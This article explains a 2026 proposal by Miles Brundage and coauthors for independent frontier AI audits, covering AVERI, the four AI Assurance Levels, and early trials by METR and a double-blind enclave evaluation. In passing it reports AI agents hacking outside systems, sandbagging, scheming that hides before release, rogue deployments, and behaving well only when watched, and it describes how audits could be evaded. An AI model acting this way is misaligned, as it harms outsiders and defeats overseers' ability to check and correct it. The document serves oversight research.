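# The frontier AI auditing proposal of Miles Brundage and coauthors, and its AI Assurance Levels

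## What the proposal is and what it takes from older kinds of audit

Frontier AI auditing is a proposed system of outside checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Independent experts would test a company's claims about safety and security against its confidential evidence, then publish a conclusion that customers, investors, governments and the public could rely on. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and 47 coauthors set out the idea in a long paper in January 2026. They take most of the methods from accounting, aircraft certification, product testing and weapons inspection, where inspectors also have to judge organisations that would rather not show everything, and they try to avoid repeating some serious mistakes made in those fields.

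### From OpenAI to AVERI

Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist on the policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior advisor for "AGI readiness". By this he meant how prepared the company and the world were to develop and govern increasingly capable AI. His teams started the company's programme of external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first several system cards, in which a developer describes a new system's properties and risks.

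In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage said he left in October 2024 largely because he wanted to be independent. He wanted to publish more freely than the company's review allowed, and he thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working inside it. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He planned to work on, among other things, how a company could prove its systems safe without revealing secrets that a competitor could copy or a criminal could misuse. The 2026 paper is in large part an attempt to solve that problem.

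In 2025 Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that works to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It launched publicly on 15 January 2026, together with the paper. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) reports Brundage as saying he learned at OpenAI that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules." AVERI studies what standards audits should meet, builds tools for them and plans a few pilot audits. It expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do most of the auditing, and does not intend to become a large auditing firm itself.

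The idea predates the institute. In April 2020, while Brundage was still at OpenAI, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that ethical principles were too vague to hold a developer to, and that outsiders needed claims they could check. The first of their ten recommendations was a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. They proposed giving auditors "privileged and secured access" to private information, and acknowledged that nobody had established good practice for auditing AI and that somebody would have to pay for it. Their scope was wider than the 2026 paper's in one respect, since an auditor might also check claims about fairness and privacy, including bias in search engines. The 2026 paper concentrates on safety and security and on a much smaller group of companies, and goes into far more detail about what an auditor should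 see.

Both papers have dozens of authors, and both carry a note that authorship does not imply endorsement of everything in them. The 48 names on the later paper are therefore better evidence of how many people contributed than of their agreement on any particular recommendation.

### What the terms mean

Brundage and his coauthors define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance, on a broad set of capability tests, is no more than a year behind the best. A model that led the field in January 2026 will leave this category about a year later if progress continues, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The authors chose capability over other measures, such as the computing power or money that went into a model, because they think capability bears more directly on risk, and they want the newest systems to get the closest scrutiny because people understand those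 least.

The proposal covers developers, meaning companies that train such models or substantially extend what they can do, but not firms that only build products on somebody else's model. It concentrates on closed-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) the developer keeps to itself. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could pass the capability test and still fall mostly outside the scheme, because the problem of access and the safeguards are different for such models.

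Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, an auditor verifies the figure by comparing it with the records. Evaluation is broader. It means measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, whether or not the company has claimed anything. Testing whether a model can write working attack code is an evaluation. An audit, in the general sense, is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A frontier AI audit combines verification with evaluation against relevant standards, and it must be done by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

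The definition needs to include evaluation because an audit that only verified claims would reward companies for claiming very little. For example, a developer that said only that it had "thought about safety" before a release would pass.

### The argument for letting outsiders in

Brundage and his coauthors begin their case for auditing with those outside an AI company who depend on what it reports about its own tests. This group includes hospitals choosing a model, insurers pricing a policy, governments deciding whether to intervene, and people who never use the product but could be harmed by its misuse.

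Brundage and his coauthors accept that companies have sound reasons not to solve this problem by publishing everything. Some of the evidence is commercially valuable, and some would help attackers. A detailed account of how a safeguard works also shows how to break it, and developers already withhold details of how they think somebody might use a model to build a biological or chemical weapon. Testing the public product from outside is not enough either, because a company may run its riskiest systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer restrictions to selected customers.

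That leaves the company to judge its own evidence, and it has reasons to be lenient. It wants to release products quickly and keep up with competitors, which can put pressure on its safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. Even a company acting in good faith can miss risks, because people who work closely together tend to stop voicing doubts, and a developer may not know enough about subjects such as crime or biology to foresee how others will use its system. Buyers also have no reason to pay more for a careful company's product if they can't distinguish it from that of a careless company, which can make the same safety claims while spending less. The proposal is therefore to have independent experts examine the confidential evidence and make their conclusions public.

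The premises seem hard to dispute, and Brundage argued in *The Launch of AVERI* that accepting them does not require any particular view of AI's dangers. People who see AI as a "normal technology" like electricity can accept them too, since whole industries grew up to check that electrical goods were safe. To show how little scrutiny AI gets, Brundage had several AI systems score technologies on the outside checks that apply to them. He warned readers not to take the details seriously, and the exercise illustrates the point but does little to prove it. Better evidence for outside checks comes from government institutes in the United States and Britain, whose tests of unreleased models found problems that the developers had missed and then fixed. Brundage and his coauthors propose going beyond such tests of models by public bodies. They want private firms to audit entire companies, with governments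 setting the rules and punishing negligent auditors. They prefer private auditors because governments struggle to pay for and keep the necessary experts, and to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight.

If money and goodwill bias a company's judgement of itself, they can also bias an evaluator the company selects. The Federation of American Scientists observed in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on evaluations that companies produced themselves or bought from vendors they chose. Soon afterwards, Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. More outside testing is therefore only part of what Brundage and his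 coauthors want.

The proposal has eight principles: a defined scope of risks, a view of the whole organisation, explicit levels of assurance, deep but secure access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigorous methods and clear communication of the results.

Many industries acquired outside checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a drug killed more than 100 people. Brundage and his coauthors hope that AI can adopt outside checks without such a disaster. They have at least one encouraging example in aviation, whose early leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

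### Financial auditing

Brundage and his coauthors borrow most from accountancy. Modern financial auditing developed in the nineteenth century, when investors sent money across borders, notably into American railroads, and needed someone they trusted to check the books. Customers of frontier AI companies are in a similar position. In the proposal's analogy, a system card corresponds to a financial statement. A company's safety measures, security and records of computing use correspond to internal controls, the procedures an accountant tests before trusting the figures.

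Brundage and his coauthors also copy the practice of grading how much confidence an audit supports. A reviewer who gives "limited" assurance has done modest work and found nothing glaringly wrong, while "reasonable" assurance takes more work and supports more confidence, though not certainty. They extend these two grades to four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, with reasonable assurance corresponding roughly to AAL-2. They concede that work at the lowest level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, so a reader who sees only the word "audit" may overestimate how thorough the review was.

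The proposal also borrows the distinction between error and fraud from older kinds of audit. An error is an honest misstatement, while fraud is deliberate, and whoever commits it will usually try to hide it. Auditors therefore need different methods for each. They can look for errors by sampling some documents and asking the staff to explain them, but if the staff have doctored the documents, they will mostly get false information this way. Financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Brundage and his coauthors conclude that an auditing scheme must either state openly that it does not cover certain kinds of deception, or invest in unusually deep access, intensive checks and strong penalties for misrepresentation. Their lower assurance levels mostly take the first approach and the upper levels the second.

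Accountants have never quite managed to explain this limit to the public. Many people believe a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. The profession calls this difference the expectations gap. To narrow it, Brundage and his coauthors want each audit report to state its level of assurance, its assumptions and the conditions under which its conclusion holds. It is uncertain whether this would work, because financial auditors also word their reports carefully and the gap remains.

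Brundage and his coauthors most want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in the early 2000s. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. The consulting undermined the auditing because Arthur Andersen's consultants had helped design some of what its auditors then had to examine, and because the firm had an incentive to keep Enron happy. An auditor who objected risked losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fee.

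Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which reduced some conflicts between advising and auditing and established the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit body sets standards for audits of listed companies, inspects the firms that perform them and disciplines auditors for misconduct. Brundage and the coauthors treat it as a possible template for overseeing AI auditors. Financial auditing is the profession they imitate most closely, but after two decades of effort it still has not solved the problem of auditors depending on the clients who pay them. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail. Wirecard, a German payments company, became another major auditing scandal long after the act passed.

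The analogy is weakest on standards. Accountants have a common unit, money, and detailed shared rules about what counts as revenue or debt. AI evaluators have nothing comparable. They start from different assumptions about who might do harm and how, they score results differently, and they often don't state what would count as a failure. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it has a dangerous capability. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argued that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what the systems can do, and called for public, standardised tests. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, which AVERI staff helped to write, covers evaluators' independence, access and disclosure, but not how safe a developer has to be. Brundage called it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed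 "gold standard" for audits. Until one exists, an auditor can hold a company to the law, its own policies and informal good practice, and the part of the audit based on the company's policies will be lenient if those policies are.

### Aviation

Commercial flying in rich countries is exceptionally safe, which Brundage and his coauthors attribute to several combined layers of protection: approval of new designs in advance, flight testing, compulsory reporting of accidents and serious incidents, and sometimes criminal charges. Their proposal adopts the layering and the attention to near-misses. It also takes the safety case from aviation and other fields where failure can kill people, such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

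These fields supply the reason for auditing companies as well as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency attributed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to flaws in the reactor's design and to a long series of human errors and broken operating rules. An inspector who had looked only at the reactor would have missed the human errors and broken rules. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss AVERI's work in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, and one of the main themes is the shift from judging single models to judging the organisations behind them.

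The proposal treats the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gradually handed more of its certification work to Boeing. According to the proposal, Boeing came to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Boeing employees called "Authorized Representatives" were supposed to act for the FAA. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers concerned about the schedule often overruled technical experts who objected. In 2020, Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

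The people checking the aircraft knew it well and could see the evidence, but they were not free to act on what they saw. This suggests that expertise and access, which much of the proposal concentrates on, are worth little without independence. Brundage and his coauthors draw that conclusion, and they also conclude that a regulator without its own technical experts can become a rubber stamp. They use the second point to argue for private auditors, who can pay better salaries, but private auditors would not necessarily resist pressure any better. An auditing firm that hopes for next year's contract has some of the same worries as a Boeing employee, and only the way the firm is chosen and paid can remove them.

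Aircraft certification also takes months, and the certified design stays the same until somebody formally changes it. An AI developer can alter a system within days without training a new model, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or routing some users' requests to a different model. Each change may make harmful use easier, even though the product's name stays the same. Outside evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks for their work, and sometimes get only days. Brundage and his coauthors therefore insist on continuous monitoring and on conclusions that lapse when the system changes. Auditors can learn little from aviation about how to do this at such a pace.

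### Product testing, penetration testing and arms control

Brundage's favourite everyday comparison, which he made to Kahn, is with a vacuum cleaner whose batteries an independent laboratory has tested for fire risk. Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known tester of this kind, puts its mark on some 22 billion products a year. Brundage and his coauthors hope that, as with such laboratories, companies will pay for tests voluntarily if buyers avoid untested goods, although they note that full participation has often required a legal mandate. They borrow from food safety the practice of testing at several stages, so that a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. They also draw from it the warning that one company's failure can damage the reputation of others. After a Chinese manufacturer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, consumers distrusted Chinese milk for at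 least a decade, whoever had produced it. Unlike a battery, an AI system may deliberately do worse in a test than it could, which Brundage and his coauthors expect to become more likely. It may also do damage during the test. Taylor described disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outsiders' computer systems while under evaluation.

Penetration testing is closer to the hands-on technical work of an AI auditor. A company hires experts to try to break into its network. They combine small weaknesses in ways that a checklist would never suggest, and the company fixes the holes before the next round. Brundage and his coauthors want AI auditors to think like attackers while cooperating with the company, and to avoid static lists of requirements. In both fields, a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety. A successful break-in shows that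 the defences are inadequate, but a better-funded attacker might still succeed where the testers failed. Likewise, the worst behaviour that an evaluator draws out of a model is only a lower limit on the worst it can do.

Arms control supplies the most demanding standard, because each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and his coauthors adopt that assumption for their highest level of assurance, which they call "treaty-grade" and think might one day support an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety rules. They doubt that rival governments would open their AI companies to each other directly, so they propose independent auditors as intermediaries. AI models are harder to track than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles at a known site, but model weights are a file, which someone can copy while leaving the original in place. Computing hardware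 is easier to find and count, and Brundage singled it out for that reason when he left OpenAI, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were used for.

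## Deciding what to audit and how much assurance to seek

Nobody can yet inspect an AI company as closely as an arms-control treaty would require, and for most purposes such an inspection would be disproportionately expensive. Whoever commissions an audit therefore has to decide which risks and parts of the company it should cover, and how certain its conclusions need to be.

### The risks in scope

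Brundage and his coauthors limit audits to risks where a company's action or inaction can directly cause harm. They sort these risks into four categories.

- Intentional misuse: somebody uses a system to do harm, for example to attack computer networks, develop biological weapons, commit fraud or generate sexual images of children.
- Unintended system behaviour: a system acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user wanted, as when an agent permanently deletes critical files. The authors put loss of control here too. A system might pursue goals of its own quite coherently, but no human intended it to.
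- Information security: theft of model weights, research or customers' data, and sabotage of the models themselves.
- Emergent social phenomena: harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI and don't fit the headings of misuse or malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or psychosis that a chatbot brings on.

To check the list, the authors went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. Its categories covered everything except incidents that did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents that did little damage, such as invented citations in a machine learning book. The list therefore fits recorded harms, but this is much weaker evidence that it covers catastrophes that have not happened yet, which are a major reason for wanting audits.

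The proposal doesn't cover structural risks, which come from AI changing society as a whole. These include economic disruption, the loss of skills as people leave analysis to AI, and greater vulnerability to power cuts. The authors don't object to somebody auditing for these risks, and they think a reader could change the list of risks covered and still accept the rest of the proposal. The proposal also leaves out most questions about open-weight models.

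An auditor will find firmer rules for some categories than for others. The authors judge that company policies cover information security fully and the other three categories only in part. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't cover emergent social phenomena, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers them in part. An auditor checking whether a chatbot was making its users dependent would therefore have to rely heavily on informal good practice.

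### Why the unit is the company

An auditor can assess the tested system correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Brundage and his coauthors call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it.

An auditor who examines only a well-controlled flagship chatbot may miss riskier systems. A frontier developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions with different guardrails for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that companies used frontier models such as Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public could not yet use.

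The audited system may also change after the audit, or differ from the one the company sells. If the company loosens a filter for some users, the finding no longer describes the product, even though the weights are identical.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in a single chat may still help someone who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Academics demonstrated this technique before investigators found criminals using it. Judging parts separately can also overstate the danger, because a model with a worrying tendency to deceive may pose little risk inside strong controls.

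Lastly, a company might protect its public service with careful log-ins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. According to the proposal, at least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

The authors want a lead auditor to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. If a company can't say what its chips were used for last month, either it doesn't fully understand its own activities or it is hiding some of them. Knowing how a company is governed helps an auditor judge the rest of the evidence, because the auditor can better see who wrote a document and what they stood to gain from it. However, no standard method exists for combining all this into one judgement about a company.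 The authors hope researchers will develop an organisation-wide safety case that does so.

Bodkin and colleagues call this the most expansive audit scope in the literature they know, but they object that nobody would check whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result, which a person can do without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. If they can't, development of that piece would stop until they can. The gap also affects the rest of the audit, because auditors rely on staff interviews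 to learn how a company works in practice, and an honest engineer who no longer reads the code may give wrong answers.

### Kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and all the internal activity. Auditors may also need what the authors call "outside-the-box" access, which covers material outside the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions of the model with minimal safeguards. Without a helpful-only version, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a model can't do something dangerous or only refuses to, and so can't estimate how much harm it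 could do if the safeguards failed.

Companies resist giving auditors more access, so it is useful to know where it helps. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make, and its depth of access to the model under audit. When the networks estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people, extra queries and larger networks helped more than deeper access did. Access to a model's hidden layers was decisive when the networks had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different one. For detecting lies by four large language models, initial access to the hidden layers was crucial, but deeper access added little.

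The results support matching access to purpose, and they suggest that deep access is worthwhile mainly when someone may be cheating. They only modestly support the details of the proposal, because the cheating developer in the experiment used one simple trick on small models, and the experiment did not cover access to a company's records or staff.

In practice, investigators can get far less than any of this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

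### The four levels

Each level combines an amount of time, a degree of access and a set of methods. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The table summarises how Brundage and his coauthors describe the levels. The dates are forecasts they made in January 2026.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
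| Access | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus chain of thought and output scores; a few internal documents | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; computing records; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing accounts; authority to examine any system or decision | Full access for several independently chosen teams; tamper-evident logs; facilities at short notice |
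| Methods | Private capability tests, limited red teaming, document review, a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks built into hardware; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself |
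| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs and copies without safeguards |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
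| Taken on trust | Most of what the company states | That the sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very little |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast date | Already feasible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

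The authors call their cost estimates rough and very uncertain. Automation might lower the costs, but auditors might also spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

The biggest practical step is probably from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor depends heavily on representations, which are formal statements by company staff. An AAL-2 auditor still uses the company's documents as a guide, but draws conclusions mainly from evidence gathered first-hand. At AAL-3 everything the company does is in scope unless somebody excludes it. An AAL-4 auditor should detect any serious breach before it does significant harm, even if the company has ample resources and takes every chance to cheat.

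### An invented case

Suppose a company truthfully states that its released model cannot reliably help anyone carry out novel cyberattacks. But the company also runs a stronger model internally that can help with such attacks, and it has told nobody outside the company about it.

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks testing the released model and finds no evidence that it can help with cyberattacks. The finding is correct, and a careful report would confine it to that model, but a hurried reader will still conclude that the company has no dangerous cyber system. If the auditor asks what else the company runs, the company can leave the internal model off the list, and the auditor will mostly accept the list without checking it.

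At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the released model is the one they examined. The auditor now has some chance of finding the undisclosed model by accident. A computing record might show a large block of chips assigned to a project that nobody has mentioned, or a security engineer might bring it up in an interview. This could well happen if the company has merely been careless. If the company has prepared its records and staff to hide the model, the auditor will probably miss it. The authors list undisclosed training runs among the things AAL-2 cannot detect.

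AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor should expect to catch a hidden model, mainly through compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. Suppose the company has 100,000 AI chips, which supply 9 million chip-days over 90 days. If its declared training, research and customer traffic add up to 7 million, the auditor will want to know where the other 2 million went. Idle or broken chips will account for some of the gap, so a hidden run has to be fairly large to stand out. The auditor also needs genuine logs and has to know about all the hardware, including anything the company rents elsewhere. Once the auditor finds the model, white-box access allows a proper test of what it can do.

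A determined company could still get round this. It could falsify the logs, or use very little computing power to make the dangerous model by stripping the safeguards from one the auditor already knows about. AAL-4 is for cases like these. Chips would produce cryptographically signed evidence of their identity and configuration, several teams would check independently, and inspectors would arrive unannounced. Employees could collect a reward for reporting unexplained computing power. Even then, the auditor has to assume that the company has not invented an entirely new way to cheat.

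### Deliberate deception

The invented case shows why deception is much harder to deal with than error. An auditor can check the information it receives, but to rule out deception it must also establish that nothing important is missing. Brundage and his coauthors call this the completeness problem. It is especially hard in AI because very small acts can have large consequences. An engineer can switch off a safety feature in moments, and somebody can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

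Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed a related difficulty, the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. A company, or an AI system acting on its own, might behave well only when it is being watched. In January 2026 Brundage and his coauthors thought AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming against auditors, which was a short time compared with how long it takes to build an auditing profession.

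Some of their suggested remedies need no new technology. Auditors can sample logs at random, compare what a company publishes with what it writes internally, and offer employees protected ways to report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This discourages companies from withholding information, but only when the auditor knows what to ask for. Compute accounting helps auditors detect models they don't know to ask about, because a dangerous new model usually needs a lot of chips.

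### Which level for which company

Brundage and his coauthors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could include, for example, any company that within the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art at the time. This test would be hard to apply if the strongest model were an undisclosed internal one, because it requires knowing what the state of the art is.

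Brundage and coauthors prescribe nothing beyond this. Higher levels make sense where a mistaken audit would do more damage or where a company has strong reasons to cut corners, but someone has to weigh these considerations against the cost.

Neither of the recommended levels would reliably catch the company in the invented case, which is awkward for a proposal justified partly by companies' incentives to judge themselves leniently. In January 2026 Brundage and his coauthors judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and they argue that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting. They want the leading companies to start with pilots of AAL-3 and move on to AAL-4. The feasibility argument is reasonable, since much of what goes wrong inside companies is probably carelessness, and an AAL-2 auditor can find a good deal of that. But until auditors can deliver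 the higher levels, a favourable audit will be least informative about the companies that most deserve suspicion.

### Weaknesses of the scale

A high level means only that the auditor is confident in the finding, whether or not it is favourable. An auditor could in principle conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and coauthors mostly give favourable examples, because they expect companies to fix problems before the report comes out. If companies do, the published reports at high levels will mostly contain good news, and people will be even more tempted to read a high level as a good mark. The proposal's remedy, as for the expectations gap, is careful wording in each report.

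A favourable audit conclusion, even a well-founded one, doesn't by itself make AI safer. Miranda Bogen, a former responsible-AI lead at Meta, believes that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and his coauthors largely agree. They think safety also requires adequate standards and incentives to follow them, and that audits provide the evidence of whether companies are following them.

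Some professions would not call AAL-1 an audit, and it fits poorly with the authors' insistence on looking at the whole company. The authors acknowledge that an AAL-1 auditor knowingly risks several kinds of abstraction error and learns little about the company beyond one system. They keep the level because it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment and because evaluators can already do it.

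The levels are also loosely defined, and Brundage and coauthors call them preliminary sketches. They don't say how many people an AAL-2 auditor must interview, what share of the logs to sample, or how to classify an audit with three weeks of white-box access, which would be AAL-3 by access and AAL-1 by duration. The access labels overlap too, since AAL-1 offers "black-box" access together with chain of thought and output scores, which they elsewhere count as gray-box. The findings of Goyal and colleagues suggest that unusual mixtures of time and access might suit some tasks well, so a rigid rule could be a mistake. Without any rule, though, one firm could sell as AAL-2 what another would call AAL-1. Brundage and coauthors want an oversight body to define the levels more rigorously and funders to pay for studies of whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

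## Carrying out the audit and what early trials have shown

Nobody has yet carried out the full procedure that Brundage and colleagues describe, which begins with a contract and ends with a published conclusion that lapses when the facts change. But outside evaluators have tried several of the steps separately. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, has done much of this work.

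### Contract and scope

The contract sets out what the audit covers, what the auditor may examine, and how the auditor must handle confidential material. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so that nobody can reinterpret a disappointing one. But they want auditors to choose their own methods and be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. These demands conflict a little, and an auditor who adds a test halfway through should presumably say so in the report.

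In 2025, METR did a narrow review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which assessed the danger that Anthropic's own model might secretly work against people's interests. Anthropic had judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed after reviewing the argument. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. It fits that level because a reviewer of a company's own document depends on the company for most of the facts.

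METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

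Scope mattered even more in METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, and the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training. On the day METR published its findings, OpenAI reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. The investigators could not check this, although it may be the most important part of the explanation.

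MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an audit proposed by the evaluation company Apollo Research that would cover this gap. Outsiders would examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo expects a tendency to scheme to appear partway through training and become hidden before the final version, which is usually the only one outsiders test. Apollo has tested intermediate versions of an OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

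### Secure access

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is to have auditors work at its offices, or on laptops that the company owns and monitors. A company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none of them sees everything. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, where a few people see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Confidentiality agreements and liability for leaks give auditors a reason to be careful. Privacy law would still limit access to certain datasets, and export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

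Auditors need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to answer them, which makes the test worthless. When auditors test a model over the company's ordinary connection, however, the company receives the questions in readable form. Auditors could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but companies almost never share their models' weights.

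A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, is meant to solve both problems. It keeps data encrypted while processing it, so that even the machine's owner can't read the data. It also produces signed evidence, called an attestation, of which code it is running.

### The double-blind trial

In August 2026, AVERI and Google DeepMind announced that they had used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model. AVERI used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry body MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. Software from the non-profit OpenMined, described in its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, coordinated both runs.

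Each side first had to approve the code that the enclave would run, but both sides' code contained trade secrets. They hid the sensitive parts and had a program check that those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data over the network. Once both sides had approved the code and the enclave had produced its attestation, Google's weights and AVERI's questions went in encrypted. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report.

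In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the aim of double-blind evaluation to keeping a student from seeing exam questions in advance. They write that the pilot hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. In AVERI's report, Carly Tryens calls the method a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

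According to MINT Research's summary of the joint technical report, the protection was incomplete. Rewriting the model to run entirely on inspectable open-source code would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code stayed hidden without passing the automatic check. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google about the machine meant to keep AVERI's questions from Google.

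The trial also left most of an audit untested, including staff interviews, computing records and safety decisions. An auditor who can't see the weights needs some other way to confirm that they belong to the model customers use. The parties published no safety score, so the public learned about the method but not how Gemini performed. Google had released the model in July 2025, and by the proposal's definition it was probably no longer frontier AI when AVERI tested it. The model fitted on a single AI chip. Larger models need many chips working together, and the technical report names encrypted clusters of chips as the next milestone.

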